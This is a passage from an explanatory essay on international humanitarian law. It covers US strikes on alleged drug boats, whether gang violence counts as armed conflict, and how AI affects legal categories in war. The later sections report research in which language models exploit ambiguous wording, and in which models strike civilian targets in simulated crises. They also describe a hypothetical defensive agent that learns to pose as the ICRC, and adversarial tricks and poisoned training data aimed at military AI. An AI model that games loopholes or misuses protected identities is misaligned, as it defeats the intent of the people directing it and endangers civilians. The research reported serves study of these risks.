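Some evidence suggests the administration knew its legal argument was doubtful. Three officials told The Intercept that the legal opinion was meant to shield service members from prosecution, a purpose also found in the White House's 2002 memoranda. The senior military lawyer at Southern Command, which runs the operation, reportedly thought the strikes were illegal and was overruled by more senior officials. These accounts are second-hand. Publishing the opinion would show whether the government's lawyers examined the tests of intensity and organisation or chose their conclusion first.

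### Criminal groups that do fight

Criminal groups can be parties to an armed conflict, even though the American claim is weak. When Mexican soldiers arrested Ovidio Guzmán, a leader of the Sinaloa cartel, in Culiacán in January 2023, gunmen blocked roads and fired on aircraft, and ten soldiers and nineteen suspected cartel members died. RULAC has classified fighting between Mexico and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel as a non-international armed conflict. In Colombia, the ICRC counts the Gulf Clan, which makes much of its money from cocaine, as a party to a conflict with the state.

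The violence in Brazil is harder to classify. In October 2025, a police raid on a gang in Rio de Janeiro killed more than 120 people. The gang had rifles and used drones to drop explosives. One day of fighting, however deadly, is usually not protracted violence, but Rio has had many such raids. If they were classified as a non-international armed conflict, the police could lawfully shoot gang members on sight, and the deaths of some nearby residents could be lawful too.

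People who live under these groups may object to a high threshold for armed conflict, because it deprives them of the rules of IHL that would bind the groups directly. Heffes reports in *Armed Groups without Armed Conflict* that the ICRC was concerned about 380 armed groups in 2025 but considered only about 130 of them parties to a conflict. The others may still drive families from their homes, close schools and recruit children.

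Heffes also shows that aid doesn't depend on classifying violence as an armed conflict. The statutes of the Red Cross movement allow the ICRC to work in what it calls "other situations of violence". A state can also prosecute gang members for murder even if no war crime has been committed. These are reasons not to lower the threshold for armed conflict merely to help civilians.

Another question is whether the violence of several groups can be added together. In January 2024 Ecuador's president declared a non-international armed conflict with 22 gangs and ordered the armed forces to "neutralise" them. Ecuador's Constitutional Court repeatedly found that the declaration did not meet the legal tests for one. It distinguished serious crime from military hostilities and refused to combine the violence of the 22 groups because they were not acting together.

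The argument for adding up the violence of separate gangs is that soldiers and residents experience it as a whole. A country might suffer thousands of killings a year while no single gang reaches the threshold for an armed conflict. But many of those killings result from gangs fighting each other. Treating rivals as one enemy would let the army kill a member of the least violent gang because of what the most violent one had done. The combined enemy would also have no commander to enforce the laws of war or agree to a ceasefire.

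The ICRC's compromise, which allows the violence of several groups to be counted together when they coordinate, fits Ecuador's facts better than the president's decree did. The case for an armed conflict is stronger in Haiti, where rival gangs in Port-au-Prince formed a coalition, Viv Ansanm, and from early 2024 jointly attacked prisons, police stations and the airport. Armed groups control about 85 percent of the city. Under the ICRC's rule, a lawyer could reasonably conclude that a non-international armed conflict (NIAC) exists there, without accepting that every violent gang in the region is at war.

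None of these conflicts by itself would justify the boat strikes. If Mexico is fighting the Jalisco cartel, the parties are Mexico and the cartel. The United States can join such a fight with the consent of the country's government, and its troops began joint operations with Ecuador's in March 2026. Hegseth said in August that Colombia, Guatemala and Honduras had agreed to similar missions, though Guatemala disputed this, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Forces Strike Kills Six Alleged Narco-Terrorists in Caribbean Sea* (2026). Consent allows foreign troops to enter a country but does not create an armed conflict, so in Ecuador, where the highest court has found no armed conflict, American soldiers would still have to follow law-enforcement rules unless the fighting changed.

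### The cases in court

The government maintains that judges may not review the President's finding that a conflict exists. *Hamdan* is an awkward precedent for this position, because the Supreme Court rejected another president's reading of Common Article 3. But the Court did not have to decide whether there was enough violence for an armed conflict to exist.

The lawsuit over the secret opinion may never reach that question, because it concerns only whether the government can keep the opinion secret. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act, and a federal court in New York heard arguments on 24 June 2026, according to the center's *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026). In a letter to Judge Paul Engelmayer on 16 July, the ACLU (2026) argued that testimony at a Senate hearing the day before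 showed that the government had adopted the opinion as its "working law" for the strikes. An agency generally cannot withhold such law as internal advice, but it can still claim that the text is classified.

Two damages suits could test the strikes themselves:

- In January 2026 the families of two Trinidadian men sued over a strike that killed them on 14 October 2025. They filed in Massachusetts, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026).
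- In November 2026 Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first suit by survivors, in Pittsburgh. They allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March and severely burned two of the seventeen crew.

Outside the United States, the family of a Colombian fisherman, Alejandro Carranza, complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in December 2025. The Commission held a hearing on the strikes on 13 March 2026, as the ACLU's *United Nations Special Rapporteur Ben Saul Remarks to March 2026 Hearing* (2026) records. The Commission can find that the United States violated human rights but cannot compel it to pay compensation or prosecute anyone. Saul, a UN special rapporteur, thinks the strikes are also crimes under a 1988 treaty on the safety of shipping, which would let the victims' countries claim jurisdiction. He acknowledges that American officials could still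 have immunity in foreign courts.

The fishermen's suit will probably be harder for the government to rebut on the facts, because Ecuador's navy had inspected their boat a few hours before the attack and found no contraband.

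## AI systems and legal categories in war, 2025 to 2026

Much of the argument over the boat strikes concerned whether the men aboard had done anything that made them lawful targets. The same question arises for civilians who join a war through cyber operations, and it is harder to answer when they leave most of the work to an AI system.

Ukraine's IT Army is the best-known case of civilians joining a war this way. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes it, using a 2022 study by Stefan Soesanto. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov called for volunteer hackers. Within weeks their Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers. Administrators posted targets two or three times a week, and volunteers used shared tools to flood them with traffic. The targets included Russian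 banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. The IT Army also had an in-house team with likely links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services.

Most of the volunteers are civilians, so Russian forces may target one of them only while he is taking a direct part in hostilities. He lacks a soldier's immunity whether or not he is taking part, so Russia could prosecute him if it caught him.

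### The ICRC's three criteria

The Geneva Conventions and their Protocols do not define direct participation. In 2009 the ICRC published an interpretation that does not bind states but that lawyers often use as a starting point. Under ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a civilian's act must meet all three of these criteria:

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that IHL protects from attack. The harm need not actually happen.
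2. **Direct causation.** The act must be likely to cause the harm "in one causal step", or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict by harming another. A gang that blackmails an arms company purely for money does not meet this criterion.

Many of the IT Army's operations probably fail the first criterion. In the ICRC's view, interfering with military computer networks can meet it, but manipulating other networks does not if this has no military effect and causes no death, injury or destruction. A volunteer who blocks a pharmacy's website for an afternoon therefore keeps his protection, although Russia may treat the act as a crime.

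The expansive reading of IHL protects at least essential civilian data as objects. If that includes a bank's records, a volunteer who wipes them has arguably destroyed a protected object, which could make him a lawful target. On the restrictive reading, he has only manipulated a network. A government that favors the expansive reading to protect its pension records may therefore also be increasing the number of hackers whom soldiers can lawfully kill.

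The second criterion separates fighting from the work that makes fighting possible. Workers who make ammunition remain protected, even though they are essential to an army, because somebody else has to fire what they make. A truck driver who brings ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives it from the factory to a port is not. An operation can have many direct participants. In a drone strike, they include the pilot, the person marking the target and the commander, even though only a few of them do anything that would cause the harm by itself.

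Participation depends on specific acts. The ICRC rejects the idea that a civilian who has repeatedly taken part remains a target between acts because he probably intends to take part again. Subscribing to a Telegram channel is even further from a hostile act, so a government that treated all 300,000 subscribers as fighters would be over-classifying them. If members of the in-house team belong to Ukraine's armed forces, however, they are targets even when they are not working, because they are soldiers.

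### Three volunteers

Saito and colleagues ask how the causation test applies to three volunteers who use AI against Russian military or logistics networks. They assume that each meets the other two criteria.

A volunteer asks a language model to help write a program for disrupting a military website. He edits it, chooses the target and starts the operation himself. The model saves him some work, but the harm still follows directly from his actions, so he is taking a direct part in hostilities.

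Another volunteer uses an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out a series of actions. The agent proposes steps he might not have thought of, and he approves or rejects each one. Saito and colleagues think he is also taking a direct part in hostilities, because he makes the final decisions. This depends on his actually making them, and a tired volunteer who approves everything is deciding very little. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that approval becomes a weaker safeguard as systems get better at generating and presenting the options.

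The last volunteer tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider. He sets some limits, starts the system and leaves. Over the following hours or days, the agents choose which computers to enter, and how and when to enter them, without further input from him. Saito and colleagues knew of no volunteer in the war who had used such a system, but they think the technical barrier is low. They cite Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human direction.

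They argue that the volunteer who sets a goal and then leaves does not cause the harm in "one causal step", because the system makes a series of decisions between his act and the harm. He doesn't qualify as part of a coordinated operation either, because that part of the test was written for several people with separate roles and nobody else is involved. The operation also isn't "concrete" when he acts, since the agents have not yet worked out what it will involve.

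He would then count as an indirect participant, like a weapons scientist, and keep his protection from attack. Saito and colleagues consider this a failure of the test, because he deliberately directed a system against a military target. They also think it leaves unclear when his participation begins and ends.

### How much the volunteer decides in advance

To locate the problem, Saito and colleagues propose a scale of "goal-specification granularity", meaning how much of an operation a person fixes before the system starts. It has five levels:

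| Level | What the person fixes | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target, the method and every step | Nothing important |
| 2 | The target and the general method | The particular technique |
| 3 | The target, such as one computer | The method |
| 4 | A group of targets, such as the computers at one fuel depot | Which of them to enter, and how |
| 5 | An objective, such as disrupting a military fuel network | The depots, the computers and the methods |

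A volunteer who writes his own program with a model's help is at level 1. A volunteer who approves each step is at level 3 or 4, because the scale measures only his initial instructions, not his later approvals. Saito and colleagues assign level 5 to a volunteer who sets a goal and leaves, and they think the existing test no longer works at that level.

That placement is doubtful because he named the organisation he wanted to disrupt, which is close to level 4, where they think lawyers can still apply the test with some difficulty. The boundary needs to be clearer if one more detail in his instructions can change him from a protected civilian to a lawful target.

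The scale would also be hard to use. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting AI agents log the level of each operation. None of the governance tools they reviewed does this. They acknowledge that a hacker running the system on his own computer would leave no such log, and that one using a hosted service could disguise a broad goal by splitting it into smaller instructions.

### Mines and delayed devices

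The strongest reply is that the law already covers weapons that cause harm after the person who set them has left. The ICRC lists mines, booby traps, timer-controlled devices and computer network attacks, and treats the causal link between the act and the harm as direct regardless of the time or distance between them. Someone who lays a mine is taking a direct part in hostilities when he lays it, even though he does not know who will step on it or when.

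Saito and colleagues anticipate this comparison and argue that it does not hold. They say a mine or a computer worm carries out a decision its user has already made. The person laying a mine, for example, has settled what will set it off and what it will do. AI agents, they argue, gather information and form a plan their user never saw.

This difference between the technologies is real, but its legal relevance is less clear. The standard in the ICRC's guidance is the harm that a person's act "may reasonably be expected" to cause directly, and the person need not have chosen the method. A man who sets a trained dog on a sentry doesn't choose where it bites, but nobody would compare him to a weapons scientist. The scientist is protected because another person still has to decide to use the weapon, whereas the agents need no further human decision once the volunteer has started them.

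Saito and colleagues can point out that, under the guidance, an unbroken chain of events is not enough to make causation direct. Someone who assembles a bomb in a workshop does not directly cause the explosion, even if it inevitably follows. But the guidance contrasts him with the person who plants and detonates the bomb, and starting the agents is much closer to planting a bomb than to assembling one. Saito and colleagues also note that Schmitt argued in 2010 that "one causal step" was underspecified even for traditional cases, so the analysis should not rely too heavily on that phrase.

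The better view is therefore that the volunteer takes a direct part when he prepares and starts the operation. This view also gives a workable end point. Unless he keeps supervising the agents, his participation ends when he has finished that work, as it does for someone who has laid a mine and gone home. Russian forces may arrest him a week later but may not kill him for what he did. They would seldom find him in time to attack him lawfully, which is reasonable because he is a civilian who is no longer taking part.

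The scale is still useful for the vaguest instructions. If someone tells an AI agent only to "help Ukraine" and it breaks into a military network, that person may not reasonably have expected the break-in, and it would be hard to call the instruction a hostile act. More detailed instructions are better evidence of what the person expected.

Their reading of the current test would also create an incentive they do not discuss. If vaguer instructions preserved a volunteer's protection, a government could exploit the classification by handing out autonomous tools and telling its volunteers to type as little as possible. The volunteers would do the same damage to the enemy but be harder to target lawfully.

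### Whether language models exploit loopholes

AI systems that advise armies might also engage in classification gaming. The nearest experimental evidence comes from much simpler disputes over words.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave language models a goal and then an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. In one set of scenarios, the user asked for "some" of the model's objects, and the model had to comply while keeping as many as possible. Handing over one gold ring out of a hundred complies on a strained reading of "some", though the user almost certainly wanted more.

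Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, about two-thirds. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the other models usually gave more than one. To check for misunderstanding, the researchers separately asked the models whether the user wanted one object or several. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini answered correctly every time.

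Other scenarios were closer to legal drafting. A tax law or card-game rule applied if "A and B or C" was true, with no comma to show which words belonged together. Each case had a second version in which the payoffs for the two readings were swapped, so a model could gain in both only by changing its reading to suit the payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, did this most, but even Claude was far from doing it every time. In one card game, Claude set out both readings in its written reasoning and then chose the one worth 90 points instead of 10.

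The larger models usually followed the rules when the wording was clear, so they were not simply picking the better number. The tax results are harder to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less. For those models, the goal may not have conflicted with the purpose of the law as they interpreted it.

The researchers also used 36 stories from earlier work on how people exploit loopholes. How likely people are to do this depends on whether they are dealing with a boss, an equal or a subordinate, but the models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The price of the objects made no difference either, so a model that withheld sports cars also withheld paper clips.

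In these experiments, some models could recognise two readings and choose the convenient one. Because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, the results do not show that models look for loopholes on their own. But an army would also supply such a goal if it told a model to find a lawful way to disable an enemy's banks.

### Targeting in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what AI models select as targets in 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The crises took place in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each, one model played all six countries over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes.

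The menu included five military targets, five civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp, and five "dual-use" ones, including a railway station and a power facility. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian and dual-use targets separately, because a dual-use site may be a military objective.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
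| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Llama and Gemini were the only pair of models with a statistically reliable difference in their average number of strikes on civilian targets. The models did not differ reliably in how often they chose dual-use targets. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target. This estimate rose from about 17 in the first four turns to about 28 in the last five.

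Drinkall warns that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes. He also had no human players for comparison. The dual-use figures are weak evidence of legality or illegality, because a lawyer would need to know what each railway station was being used for. The civilian figures are more worrying, but a model that bombs a refugee camp breaks the rule of distinction openly, without relabelling the camp.

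The models in both experiments are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to judge whether each recommendation complied with IHL. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 percent of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31 to 38.5 percent. Compressing the small models to use less memory lowered their compliance further, in one case from 31 to 7.5 percent.

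Models that mentioned more of the relevant legal constraints complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a rule rather than deliberately breaking it. The correlation supports this but cannot prove it, because a model that reasoned its way around a rule might not mention it either. Two of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also the two highest-scoring models in the test, which is a reason to treat the exact scores with caution.

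Refusals were a poor indicator of legal caution. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude but complied with the law less often. The three closed commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused those set in the former Soviet Union, which involved similar violence.

None of these experiments tests whether a model will reclassify a conflict or an operation to escape IHL, and a limited search found no 2026 study that does. Researchers could adapt the paired tax cases to test this by giving a model the same account of a border clash twice, once when calling it an armed conflict would help the model's side and once when it would hurt. If the model changed its classification to suit its side, that would be good evidence of gaming. Researchers could do the same with the deletion of civilian data, and should include clear cases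 to check that the model understands the law.

### A computer that poses as the Red Cross

In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese describe how an AI system could exploit a legal category without anyone asking it to. Armies are investing in AI agents that defend their networks, and some of these agents learn by trial and error. An agent trained to reduce successful intrusions might learn that law-abiding opponents leave the ICRC's systems alone, and might then disguise a military network as one of them.

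This argument describes a possibility rather than an experiment or incident. The scenario is plausible because defensive systems already use decoys, and a system that learns only from the number of intrusions would not learn to treat the red cross differently from any other disguise. The army would gain the protection of a humanitarian organisation while continuing to use the network for war. If opponents stopped trusting the emblem, this would harm the real ICRC and the people it helps.

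Kwik and Wiese think misusing the emblem would break the rule even if the operators did not know about it, because the ban does not depend on intent or on whether the trick works. Posing as an ordinary civilian network appears to be permitted if the purpose is purely defensive. The law on perfidy, which forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming protection, is harder to apply to a trick that nobody planned. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* limits its proposed definition to deliberate bad faith by a system's designers or operators, and excludes behaviour the system develops on its own.

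The practical solution is for developers to specify which identities an agent may never copy. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem with a certificate that other computers can verify. The emblem would make impersonation much harder, but only if an opponent's software checked for it.

### Whether deceiving an AI system is an attack

Military AI can also make it unclear which side is the attacker. Suppose state B fires a missile that uses image recognition to find a radar station in state A, and A's soldiers trick the software so that the missile misses. If this makes them attackers, the rules on attack require them to consider what the missile will hit instead, but if B remains the only attacker, only B has that duty.

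The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* suggests that simply deflecting a weapon is hard to describe as an attack, because the violence still comes from the state that fired it. But if A's soldiers steer the missile into B's barracks, they are using it as their own weapon. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two, such as when A's soldiers are not trying to hit anything but know that a deflected missile will probably land on a block of flats.

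Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. The test covers both misleading inputs and corrupted training data, according to *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?*, a summary from the Asser Institute, the research centre where he works. Under this test, A's soldiers would probably be attackers if they could foresee that the missile would hit the flats. A soldier who wears a pattern that hides him from a camera would not be an attacker, because the likely result is only that the system fails to detect him.

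Corrupting training data is harder to classify, because the harm may come months later and in a place the saboteur could not have predicted. That alone should not excuse him. A mechanic who loosens a bolt on a warplane doesn't know where it will crash either, but he can foresee that it may kill people. If the corrupted system stops working and the army withdraws it without anyone being hurt, whether the sabotage was an attack depends on whether loss of functionality counts as harm.

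The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* notes that few writers have examined how such countermeasures fit particular rules of IHL. Until states settle this, each side can blame the other for the deaths in the flats. B can claim that A redirected the missile, and A can claim that it was only defending itself. Foreseeability is a good answer to both claims because it can apply to more than one party. If B knew that its software was easy to fool and fired over a crowded city anyway, A's interference does not excuse B's failure to take precautions.
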